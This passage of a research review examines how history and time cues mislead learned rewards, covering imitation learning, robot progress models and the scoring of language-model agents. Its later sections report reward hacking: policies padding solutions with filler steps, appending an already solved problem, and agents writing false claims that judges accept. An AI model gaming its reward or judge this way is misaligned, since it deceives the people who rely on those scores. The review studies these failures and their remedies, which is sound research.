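The observation in these tests included the car's speed, which is probably most of what a driver would need from earlier frames. When the researchers removed the speed, the result reversed. The single-frame policy completed 9.2% of the trips, and the policy with history completed 25.7%. So whether the same six frames helped or hurt depended on whether the observation already contained the important information about the past.

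A policy can also become a copycat without seeing earlier frames. *MOON* (2026) cites the "inertia problem" that Codevilla and colleagues described, in which a policy that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. The policy can tell from the current speed alone that the driver has been braking.

### Driving and robotics since 2025

Researchers still regard causal confusion as an open problem. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) cites it as the reason policies can predict recorded driving very well but drive badly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes low validation loss as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

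The problem is hard to see in most tests because a recorded car's future depends heavily on its past. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore kept the first second of motion from real recordings and added new destinations, expanding 3,888 scenarios to about 9,096. Their imitation-trained planner completed 51.0% of the original scenarios but only 30.8% of the expanded set, even though it could choose whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination. A planner that combined imitation with reinforcement learning completed 58.0% of the original scenarios and 49.6% of the expanded set.

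This drop is only indirect evidence of copying, because the new destinations may have required rarer manoeuvres and Zhou and colleagues didn't train a planner without history for comparison. The combined planner also received the destination as an input. It got stuck much less often, but it collided in 22.3% of the expanded scenarios and left the road in 26.8%, compared with 15.6% and 8.9% for pure imitation. Reinforcement learning alone completed 4.1%, which fits the view in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that it works better as a supplement to imitation than as a replacement.

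Not all harm from history comes from copying. *MOON* studies agents that follow written directions using a camera, and finds that storing past frames makes it harder for them to change course after a wrong turn. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the stored frames with copies of the current frame, or with noise of the same length. Neither replacement shows what the agent did earlier, so copying past behaviour can't be the main cause.

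It is also unclear how much of the problem more data would solve. Park and Levine (2026) point out in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that many of the studies used only around 50 to 300 demonstrations per task. They built a simulator that continuously generates new demonstrations, designed to depend on the past as human ones do. On two manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely despite this unlimited supply, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Two explanations they consider are that frequent choices let errors accumulate, and that a policy without memory can't reproduce behaviour that depends on the past.

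### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

Tien and colleagues found the same combination of accurate prediction and poor behaviour in memoryless reward models. They recorded trajectories from a well-trained policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program then labelled pairs of trajectories by their true return. A small network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps. The three main tasks were reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a patient's arm, all with a robot arm. The results are averages over three runs.

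| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| True return, learned-reward policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, true-reward policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Predicted return, learned-reward policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
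| Predicted return, true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The learned reward ranked the worse policy above the better one in every task, so policy training had successfully maximised the wrong reward. In the scratching task, for example, the reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

In the feeding task, the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In the scratching task, the success rate never exceeded 1.3%. In the reaching task, the reward model trained on the largest dataset was more accurate than the one trained on the smallest (96.6% versus 93.9%), but the resulting policy had a much lower true return (−42.7 versus −13.3).

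The reward model did better on HalfCheetah, a simpler task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. The learned reward still ranked a bad policy above a good one after training on 780 comparisons, but ranked them correctly after training on 52,326. The policy trained on that reward did poorly anyway, which the researchers attribute to a failure of policy training.

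### Removing inputs and hiding them

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the size of the action. The reward model also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and how fast the joints turned. Fast turning was associated with slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the model learned to give it a small bonus. The policy exploited this bonus by spinning the arm.

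When Tien and colleagues removed all these distractors, the policy improved drastically. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. A reward model can therefore learn an exploitable cue from an unnecessary input even if it has no memory, and there's no reason to think a step counter would be a safer input than a joint speed.

But removing unnecessary inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the false cue came from an input the model needed, the gap between spoon and mouth.

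Hiding a needed input was even more harmful. In another feeding experiment, a reward model with all the relevant inputs produced a policy that succeeded in 97.3% of trials, compared with 60.3% in the main experiment, perhaps because the reward network was larger. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials without seeing the food either, so only the reward model needed to see it.

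The model with hidden inputs also relied more on false cues, giving extra weight to one joint angle and two components of the action, none of which affected the true reward. This weakens the argument for leaving out history as a precaution, because a memoryless model may use false cues from the state to make up for the missing history.

The scratching task shows that supplying the right history may not be enough. For a scratch to succeed, the tool has to touch the itch far enough from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. The state included the relevant one-step history, the tool's previous position and force, but the model still failed to learn this rule. More data, a larger network and the removal of distractors didn't solve the problem. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully. They suspect that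 the network learns correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory more readily than rules that combine many variables in a particular context.

A larger network has some of the same disadvantages as extra inputs. The researchers compared a larger and a smaller network using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598). Only the feeding task with the largest dataset benefited steadily from larger networks.

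Tien and colleagues also tried to correct the policies during training. Penalizing the policies for leaving the training data made them worse, because they exploited the penalty too. In each of 50 rounds of another test, the researchers took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model remained accurate. New comparisons may therefore not be enough to correct a false cue, although Christiano and colleagues had found such feedback helpful.

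### How far the analogy with imitation holds

In imitation learning, the history nearly contains the label, because the expert's next action is usually the same as the last one. A history-based reward model has no such answer to copy, because a preference label compares two whole segments and appears in neither segment's history. The similarity between successive steps doesn't reveal the label either, since it is present in both the winning and the losing segment.

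A reward model with access to history faces a similar hazard only if elapsed time or some past outcome nearly determines the preference. T-REX's sampling rule would create this situation for a model with a step counter, because the preferred clip never comes from an earlier point than the other clip. An early success could also nearly determine the preference. Suppose people compare complete runs of a robot stacking cups, and the run with the earlier first grasp wins 98% of the comparisons. A reward model could retain information about the early grasp and use it to score the rest of the run, while learning little about how well the robot stacks.

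Roughly the same condition applies to reward models as to copycats. The grasp rule gets 2% of the comparisons wrong, so training favors it if the network's best approximation of the intended reward gets 5% wrong. If the early grasp predicted only 70% of the preferences, relying on it alone would leave a large loss, and training would push the model to learn more about the stacking.

A copycat policy's action becomes part of its next input, so it can repeat a wrong action indefinitely. A reward model doesn't normally read its own past scores, so its errors don't feed back into its input. But training a policy on the reward can find behaviour that triggers those errors, as it did with the spinning arm. Imitation policies aren't trained on a reward, so the copycat results are evidence that networks pick up false cues from history, but not that a policy would exploit those cues in a reward model.

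Later tests of false cues in learned rewards haven't involved history either. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, people prefer a large red box to a small blue one, so colour predicts their choices as well as size does. The researchers then swap the colours. Using people's stated reasons made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives after such changes.

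*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used a language task in which the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. A reward model trained on, say, four fruits and one other food could learn "not a fruit" instead of "unlike the others". When the four matching foods came from a different category, its accuracy often fell to about 20%, the same as guessing. The answer depends only on the five foods, so this task doesn't test whether a model misuses history.

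## Elapsed time as a shortcut in robot progress models

Robot progress models, which score how far a task has advanced, offer more direct evidence about the effect of history. Many take several video frames in order as input, and researchers have measured what happens when such a model bases its score on a frame's position in the sequence instead of its content.

### Labels that rise with the frame number

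Labelling every frame of a robot video by hand is slow, so designers often take the labels from the clock. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, treat a successful demonstration of T frames as advancing steadily from start to finish, and give frame t the label t/T. Their model R reads all the frames up to t and the instruction z, and training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t}, z) - t/T\big)^2$$

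A second term pushes the score to zero when the video and the instruction don't match. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same t/T labels for successful demonstrations. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each frame with the seconds left until the task is complete, also taken directly from the timestamps.

With labels like these, a model can predict a frame's label from its position alone. Suppose a model receives eight evenly spaced frames from a complete demonstration. The labels are 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, whatever the task, robot or camera. The model can get every label right by counting frames, without learning what a folded shirt or a closed drawer looks like. Position then works like a step counter that the designer didn't intend to include. A model that receives one frame at a time can't count frames this way.

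Counting frames causes no visible errors on successful demonstrations, because later frames are further along in the task. A common test of progress models measures how well their scores agree with frame order on successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey and test of such models, that any score that rises with time will pass this test.

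When a robot fails, as in the earlier example of the dropped cup, the score keeps rising, so the policy gets an uninformative reward.

### Hiding the position of later frames

Designers usually give a transformer the order of its inputs by adding a position embedding to each one, a vector that represents its place in the sequence. A progress model needs some information about order, for example to distinguish pushing from pulling. But if every frame has a position embedding, the model can infer progress from the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore add one to the first frame only, which marks the start of the video but gives the model no explicit position for any later frame. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same design for a model that scores T-shirt folding.

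To test their design choices, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of ReWiND on simulated robot-arm tasks and on recordings of real robots. They measured two rank correlations on 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The first is between the scores and time on successful demonstrations. The second measures whether average scores rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts correctly.

| Version of ReWiND | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts |
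|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Position embedding on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No reversed clips in training | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Adding embeddings to every frame made the model look better on successful demonstrations but made it worse at ranking attempts, which matters more for training a policy. Zhang and colleagues think the model probably learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input. The drop in ranking correlation, from 0.82 to 0.71, is modest, though. Each task has three groups to rank, and swapping two neighbouring groups lowers that task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the drop amounts to about four more such swaps across the 17 tasks.

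The same study includes LIV, a model that scores single images. After fine-tuning on the simulated demonstrations, LIV scored 0.47 on ranking attempts, lower than even the version of ReWiND with a position embedding on every frame. LIV also differs from ReWiND in its network and earlier training, so this isn't a controlled test of memory, but the result doesn't support discarding the earlier frames.

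### Playing part of a clip backwards

Another remedy changes the training videos so that position no longer determines the label. ReWiND's training procedure plays a demonstration up to a random frame and then plays some of the preceding frames in reverse. For a ten-frame video, the new clip might show frames 1 to 7 and then frames 6, 5 and 4, with labels that rise from 0.1 to 0.7 and fall back to 0.4. The last position in the clip, normally labeled 1, is now labeled 0.4. Frame 4 is labeled 0.4 both times it appears, so a model can still reliably predict the label from the image, but not from the number of frames elapsed.

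A reversed clip can also look like a failure. If the reversal starts just after a robot has grasped a cup, the robot seems to pick the cup up and then let it go. Leaving out the reversed clips lowered ReWiND's ranking correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, a much bigger drop than from using embeddings on every frame.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on real robots. They used each version of SARM to sort 36 attempts at folding a T-shirt into successes, partial successes and failures. The full model got 35 right, and a version trained without reversed clips got 30 right because it overestimated progress in attempts that went wrong. But on new human demonstrations, the two versions had almost the same average squared error, 0.009 and 0.008. For unloading dishes, the model got 30 of 36 right when trained with reversed clips and 27 when trained without them, and the errors on demonstrations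 were identical. Tests on demonstrations alone would therefore not have shown the benefit of training on reversed clips.

However, reversed clips may not teach a model to recognise real setbacks. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out that a dropped object falls while time runs forwards, whereas these clips teach the model to give backward playback a lower score. The model could learn to detect the unnatural motion instead of the lost progress. Some designers also repeat frames in training, which should teach the model to keep its score level when nothing changes.

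### Shuffled frames, irregular gaps and separate predictions

Generative Value Learning (GVL) avoids training on frame order. It gives an existing vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each one. The prompt identifies the original first frame, but the order of the rest gives no information about progress.

Shuffling the images prevents the model from using elapsed time to judge progress, but the model still has to interpret the images correctly. GVL correctly sorted only 11 of the 36 shirt-folding attempts, about what random guessing would achieve. It also ranked attempts poorly in the tests that Huang and colleagues used for RynnValue.

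RynnValue's designers changed the order and spacing of its training frames so that it would have to learn its scores from what the video shows. The model reads eight frames and predicts how many seconds remain at each one. If the frames are three seconds apart and the last one shows the completed task, the labels are 21, 18, 15 and so on down to 0. A model could learn the usual falling curve and infer each value from the frame's position. It could also learn the regular spacing of the labels, or subtract three seconds from its prediction for one frame to get the next.

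Huang and colleagues shuffled the frames in half the training sequences to make a frame's position useless as a cue to progress. The other half run mostly forwards, with a 0.3 chance of stepping back at each move. If those moves are independent, about 4% of all training sequences run strictly forwards.

They also pick the frames at random times. The gaps between frames might then be one second, seven seconds and two seconds, so the model can't subtract a fixed amount.

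The last remedy restricts attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between parts of its input. RynnValue has a separate group of prediction tokens for each frame, which it uses to compute its answer. During training, a mask blocks attention between these groups. It also blocks attention from later frames to earlier prediction tokens, because those frames could otherwise carry information about a previous estimate to the next prediction. Each prediction can still use the current frame, earlier frames and the instruction.

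### What happened without each remedy

Huang and colleagues removed these features one at a time and tested each version on robot videos from six datasets that the model had not seen in training. They report a total of 976 trajectories, including failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks. They ranked the trajectories by the model's prediction at the last frame, so videos that seemed to end closer to completion ranked higher. They put a trajectory at the bottom if the model classified its video as not matching the instruction.

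Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of trajectory pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no overall agreement and −1 is a complete reversal. The table gives the average, lowest and highest values across the six datasets.

| Version of RynnValue | Average | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
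| No language training | 0.622 | 0.472 | 0.917 |
| No attention mask in training | 0.611 | 0.472 | 0.778 |
| No prediction of time between frames | 0.578 | 0.420 | 0.778 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.207 | 0.056 | 0.667 |
| No order shuffling | 0.159 | −0.104 | 0.500 |

Without shuffling, the result is about what a model that only counts frames would produce. That model would predict that almost no time remains at the eighth frame of every video, whether or not the robot succeeded. The trajectories would then get nearly equal scores, so their ranking would be a poor guide to their quality.

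This is probably the clearest available measurement of a history shortcut in a learned reward. The versions with and without shuffling have the same type of input and the same time-based labels, and are meant to differ only in the order of the training frames. Results without shuffling were lower on all six datasets, as they were with uniform sampling. The table doesn't give the variation between repeated training runs, but an average drop of 0.5 is unlikely to be noise.

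The explanation for the uniform-sampling result is less certain. That version still shuffled the frames, so position alone can't account for its low score. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to the regular spacing of the labels, which the model could exploit without relying much on the images. Uniform sampling also reduces the variety of frame combinations in training, which may have lowered the score.

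The case for the attention mask is even weaker. Removing it reduced performance by 0.093, about as much as removing the language training, in which the model describes the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. Removing the prediction of time between frames reduced performance more. The drop without the mask is therefore too small to show that the model had been extrapolating from its earlier predictions.

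The full model trains with the mask, but its score of 0.704 comes from running it without the mask. With the mask on, the same model scored 0.646. The earlier prediction tokens apparently hold useful information about the trajectory, which the model can use safely if it hasn't learned to depend on them in training. The paper gives the number of trajectories in this test as 567, yet the full model's scores on all six datasets are exactly the same as in the main test, so the size of the main test is uncertain.

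### Adding comparisons between trajectories

Robometer keeps its frames in order and is trained to predict progress. It is also trained to predict which of two videos carries out the instruction better. Liang and colleagues give both videos eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Frame positions are also the same in both, so the model has to compare what the videos show to choose correctly.

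In the results that Huang and colleagues reproduce, Robometer scores 0.292 when trained on progress alone and 0.655 when trained with comparisons as well. But the version with comparisons was also trained on videos of failed attempts, which have no progress labels and so can't be used to train on progress alone. Liang and colleagues separated the two changes in their own test, which gives slightly different figures. The last column shows the average gap between the final scores of successful and failed attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

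| Version of Robometer | Ranking of attempts | Agreement with time | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

About 70% of the improvement in ranking came before the model was trained on any failed attempts. The comparisons at that stage included videos of different tasks and clips that ran partly backwards, so even this step changed more than the training objective. Agreement with elapsed time barely changed throughout, so a designer who checked only that measure would not have noticed that the first version scored failures only 0.08 below successes.

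A model that counts frames would score failures and successes alike, but so would a model that can't recognise failure because it was trained only on successful demonstrations. The Robometer results fit either explanation, so unlike the RynnValue test without shuffling, they can't show how much of the weakness comes from position. Comparisons also aren't the only solution, since the full RynnValue model outscored Robometer without them. But RynnValue also has different labels and training data, and its main version has about twice as many parameters, so the two averages don't isolate the effect of any one choice.

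### Labels that still follow the clock

Shuffling the frames doesn't change their labels. If a robot stands still for five seconds during a successful demonstration, RynnValue labels the task as five seconds closer to completion. A model that fits these labels perfectly will count waiting as progress if anything in the images reveals that time has passed.

Frame-based labels can also differ for the same state. Chen and colleagues report that a fully flattened T-shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long each person took to flatten and fold it. In their method, SARM, people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. Each stage then gets a fixed share of the scale, equal to the average share of time it takes across the demonstrations. Suppose flattening takes 40% of the time on average and folding takes the rest. A flattened shirt then always gets 0.4, and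 a frame halfway through folding gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Time still determines the labels within a stage, but one slow stage no longer shifts the labels of all the others.

ReWiND correctly sorted 27 of the 36 shirt-folding attempts, while SARM correctly sorted 35. ReWiND's frame-based labels appear to have contributed to the gap. Both models had position information on the first frame only and trained on reversed clips, so neither remedy explains the difference. SARM also has a separate network that identifies the current stage, which may have helped as much as its better labels did.

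In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some where the robot makes progress and then loses it. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them, but the moment-by-moment scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The models differ in many ways, so the test doesn't show whether their inputs or their labels cause this.

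### Whether a policy could exploit the shortcut

RynnValue and ReWiND test individual remedies by measuring how well a model scores recorded videos. These tests show that a history cue made the scores less accurate. They don't show that a policy exploited the cue, because they don't include training a policy on the flawed versions of the model.

Two studies did train policies with weaker progress models. In one, Liang and colleagues used versions of Robometer trained on simulated data to teach a policy two new tasks, with five runs each. Policies learned more slowly from the two simpler versions than from the version trained with comparisons and failed attempts. Slower learning is consistent with an uninformative reward but isn't evidence of exploitation, and the researchers didn't test whether the simpler versions estimated progress from the number of frames.

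Chen and colleagues used progress scores to weight the parts of human demonstrations in imitation learning. With SARM's scores, the robot folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ReWiND's scores, it folded the flattened shirt in 6 of 12 and the crumpled one in 3 of 12. Better scores produced better policies, although the size of the benefit is uncertain with so few trials. The policies learned to copy selected demonstrations rather than to maximise the score, so they had little opportunity to exploit it.

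Whether reinforcement learning could exploit a time-based score depends on how the designer turns the score into a reward. ReWiND rewards the policy with the progress score at every step and adds a bonus for success. If the score only tracked elapsed time, the policy would gain by delaying success unless the bonus outweighed the reward it could collect by waiting.

RynnValue's designers reward changes in the score instead. They define a potential Φ as minus the predicted number of seconds left, and add a multiple of γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ to the ordinary task reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of these additions, leaving out the constant multiplier, is

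$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = \gamma^n \Phi_n - \Phi_0$$

In their online training, the researchers set the final potential to zero, which leaves only −Φ₀. The policy can't change this term because it depends on the first observation. So a progress model that counts frames would not change which policy is best, as long as policy training uses the same discount factor, but it could make that policy harder to find.

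Real robots trained online with this reward succeeded in 72.5% of trials across four tasks, compared with 48.8% for robots that received only the task reward. These results show that a progress model with several frames of history can be useful in practice. They come from the full model, so they don't show how much worse the robots would have done if trained with the version without shuffling.

The remedies all keep the earlier frames but hide their position or stop it from predicting the label, so the model can still compare the present with the past. It needs that comparison for tasks like the repeated button presses in *ProgressCompass*, where a single frame isn't enough. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can still miss key events in long tasks because it reads only a sample of the frames. RynnValue also reads a small sample, and its ablation didn't include a one-frame version,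 so it can't show whether a model that misuses its history, with a score of 0.159, is any worse than one with no history.

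## Step counts and transcripts in the scoring of language-model agents

A robot can change what its camera records only by acting, but a language-model policy writes much of its own history, which is mostly text. Two kinds of model score this text. A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives an agent's run and instructions for assessing it, then returns a verdict.

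### Trained scorers and prompted judges

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the step-level score as r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾), where q is the question and p⁽ᵏ⁾ is the solution through step k. The score can depend on everything the policy has written so far, so this is a history-based reward model. It learns from labels that mark single steps as correct or incorrect, not from comparisons. People wrote 800,000 such labels for PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of this kind. Gao and colleagues instead had a language model write eight continuations from each step, and labeled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer.

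A step can be correct without being useful. If a solution is on track and the policy adds an empty remark, continuations from that point can still reach the right answer, so the remark gets a good label.

The argument that history gives a model more cues to fit applies to models trained on labels, most directly to reward models trained on preferences between whole runs but also to step-level models. A judge that is only prompted isn't fitted to any labels for the task, so its biases must come from its earlier training or from the prompt. A policy trained on its verdicts could still exploit those biases. Wang and colleagues tested both trained reward models and prompted judges on their benchmark of paired agent runs, and both did much worse on long runs.

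### Why summed scores reward extra steps

Suppose one solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, and another has ten steps that score 0.6 each. The sums are 3.6 and 6.0, so training a policy to maximise the sum favours the longer solution, even though each of its steps scores lower.

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and it learned to raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. The model received 5 for a right answer plus the sum of its step scores. At 0.9 per step, six unnecessary steps earn 5.4, more than a right answer. The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training on right answers alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data and did worse with more training. In one solution, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually produced single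 words and an emoji. Some of these scored as little as 0.12, but every positive score added to the solution's total, which reached 146.42.

This cue comes from summing the step scores and does not depend on memory. A model that scored each step in isolation would have the same fault if its scores were positive, just as adding a constant to every step favours longer segments. Memory could even help, because a model can recognise a repeated step only if it sees the earlier ones.

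The step-level models in these experiments could see the earlier steps but didn't penalise the repetition. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Stop Summation* that such models could learn to detect repetition, but currently fail because their training data don't include it. They trained a step-level model on PRM800K and used its summed scores to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. The step-level model had given higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the mathematics model learned to plan without solving the problem.

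*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found a similar pattern with two existing step-level methods. The reward rose quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell.

### Other ways of combining the scores

The table shows how five rules score the two solutions from the example and a third in which the policy takes four good steps and then six filler steps.

| Rule | Four steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.6 | Four steps at 0.9, then six fillers at 0.95 |
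|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Change in score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.9 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The last two rules come from Gao and colleagues. Under the change-in-score rule, each step's reward is its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. As with RynnValue's reward for changes, only the first score remains in the total, so adding steps doesn't change the total. Clipping subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so adding good steps can't increase a policy's reward, though bad steps can still reduce it.

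The model solved 30.3% of the problems with clipping, 30.7% with changes in score, and 31.4% with both. Both rules prevented the collapse, but on this model the step scores added little to checking the answers. A constant penalty per step was less effective. In tests on artificially padded solutions, some still received far higher returns than the original solutions.

Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score as the value of the whole solution. Their policy averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks, about the same as training on right answers alone (48.3). But an extra step can never raise the minimum, so this method favours very short responses. Around training step 270, the policy began to give empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The researchers attribute this to the step-level model, which reads from left to right and gives such a step a high score without taking into account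 that nothing follows. When they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3.

Averaging step scores doesn't remove the incentive to add steps either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that weighted the share of correct steps at 40% and an overall verdict at 60%. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, the share is 0.75, and splitting the correct steps into nine raises it to 0.9. Another version of the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The same kind of step-level model could therefore encourage more steps or fewer, depending on how the designers combined its scores.

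Repetition can also increase reward when the reward doesn't come from scoring steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also accounted for irrelevant critiques worked for longer, but the model eventually learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

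### Whether judges prefer longer runs

Judges usually assess a run as a whole instead of adding up step scores, but they may still favour a longer run because it looks more thorough. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test for this bias, which appends redundant repeated steps to a correct run and asks a judge to choose between the original and the padded version. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so that a preference for whichever run comes first isn't mistaken for a preference for length. The test measures how often the judge chooses the padded run.

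KC reports results only for the equivalent test on written answers, not for agent runs. A small open-weight judge compared ten answers in each of four languages with padded versions of the same answers. Two levels of padding and two presentation orders gave 40 judgements per language. The judge preferred the padded answer 3 times in English, 10 in Hindi, and 7 each in Arabic and Swahili. By the paper's formula, each level of padding adds only one repeated sentence, so these results offer little evidence about runs with dozens of needless tool calls.

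Length can also lower an agent's score. *LUCID* (2026) compares step ratings from a prompted GPT-5-mini with the true labels. The model's rate of positive ratings was too low by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by 30 points for longer steps. It also underrated later steps, which tend to be longer. A policy trained on these ratings might learn to write short steps and stop early. A correction that assumes judges prefer length could make a judge like this one worse.

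### What a judge misses when it sees only the reply

A designer could remove most of these cues by showing the judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such a judge misses. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk and must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. A script produced correct runs, and a program inserted one fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, into each copy. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the original correct run.

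A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 109 of those 200 faulty runs, compared with 33 of the 100 correct ones. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was the same with and without them. Its flag rate was higher on the faulty runs because it flagged many ordinary refunds, including 13 of the 17 correct full-price ones, and some fault types occurred only in refund cases. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the matching correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones. For these 200 faults, the difference was zero.

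When given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. The reply-only judge is misspecified, and training a policy on its verdicts would not reward performing the eligibility check.

The instructions mattered as well as the history. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference in flag rates fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, saw every step but flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless.

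The perfect result also didn't carry over to runs by a real agent. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model do the support work itself in 60 runs. Programmed checks found faults in 13 of them, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of the 13, while the judge that saw only the reply flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. These numbers are small, and the programmed checks couldn't detect every kind of fault.

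Judges show similarly mixed results on longer records. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records of computer-use agents that ran to as many as hundreds of steps. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was nearly as good as human annotators at recognising when the agent had completed a part of the task, with an agreement score of 94.3 to their 97.6. It was much worse at recognising whether a step had made progress, scoring 74.7 to their 94.1. A designer who wants to reward every step needs this second judgement, which the researchers note is sometimes ambiguous even for people.

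### What the agent writes and what the environment records

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge even when the agent's actions and their results stay the same.

A transcript contains tool outputs, error messages and screenshots from the environment, along with the agent's own reasoning, summaries and final reply. The history the agent writes is easier to falsify than the history the environment records. For example, the agent can claim that a customer is eligible for a refund just by writing a sentence, but to get a tool output confirming this, it has to call the tool and the customer has to be eligible.

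The judge that checked every step in Mohammadi's test was much better at catching errors in the agent's actions than false statements in its reply. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent took the correct actions but added one of four sentences containing an invented promise or claim to its reply. The judge flagged one of these sentences all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, it accepted a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge had a similar problem with runs by the real agent, where the 7 faulty runs it missed all ended with the agent looking up the order and then writing a reply that sounded like a resolution.

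A policy can discover this weakness on its own during reinforcement learning. In one experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the policy learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Unlike most of the evidence from robot progress models and imitation learning, this result includes both a policy that learned to produce the misleading text and a measurement of the lost accuracy. The researchers prevented the exploit by requiring each response to contain a single answer with nothing after it.

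A policy can also exploit accurate records. If a judge favours long runs, an agent can make twenty needless tool calls, and the environment will record them all. The record shows what the agent did, but not whether it was worth doing. In the Key task, the environment sets a flag only when the agent enters the key zone, but a language-model agent could write "I have the key" without going there.

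## Keeping the memory a task needs while removing false cues

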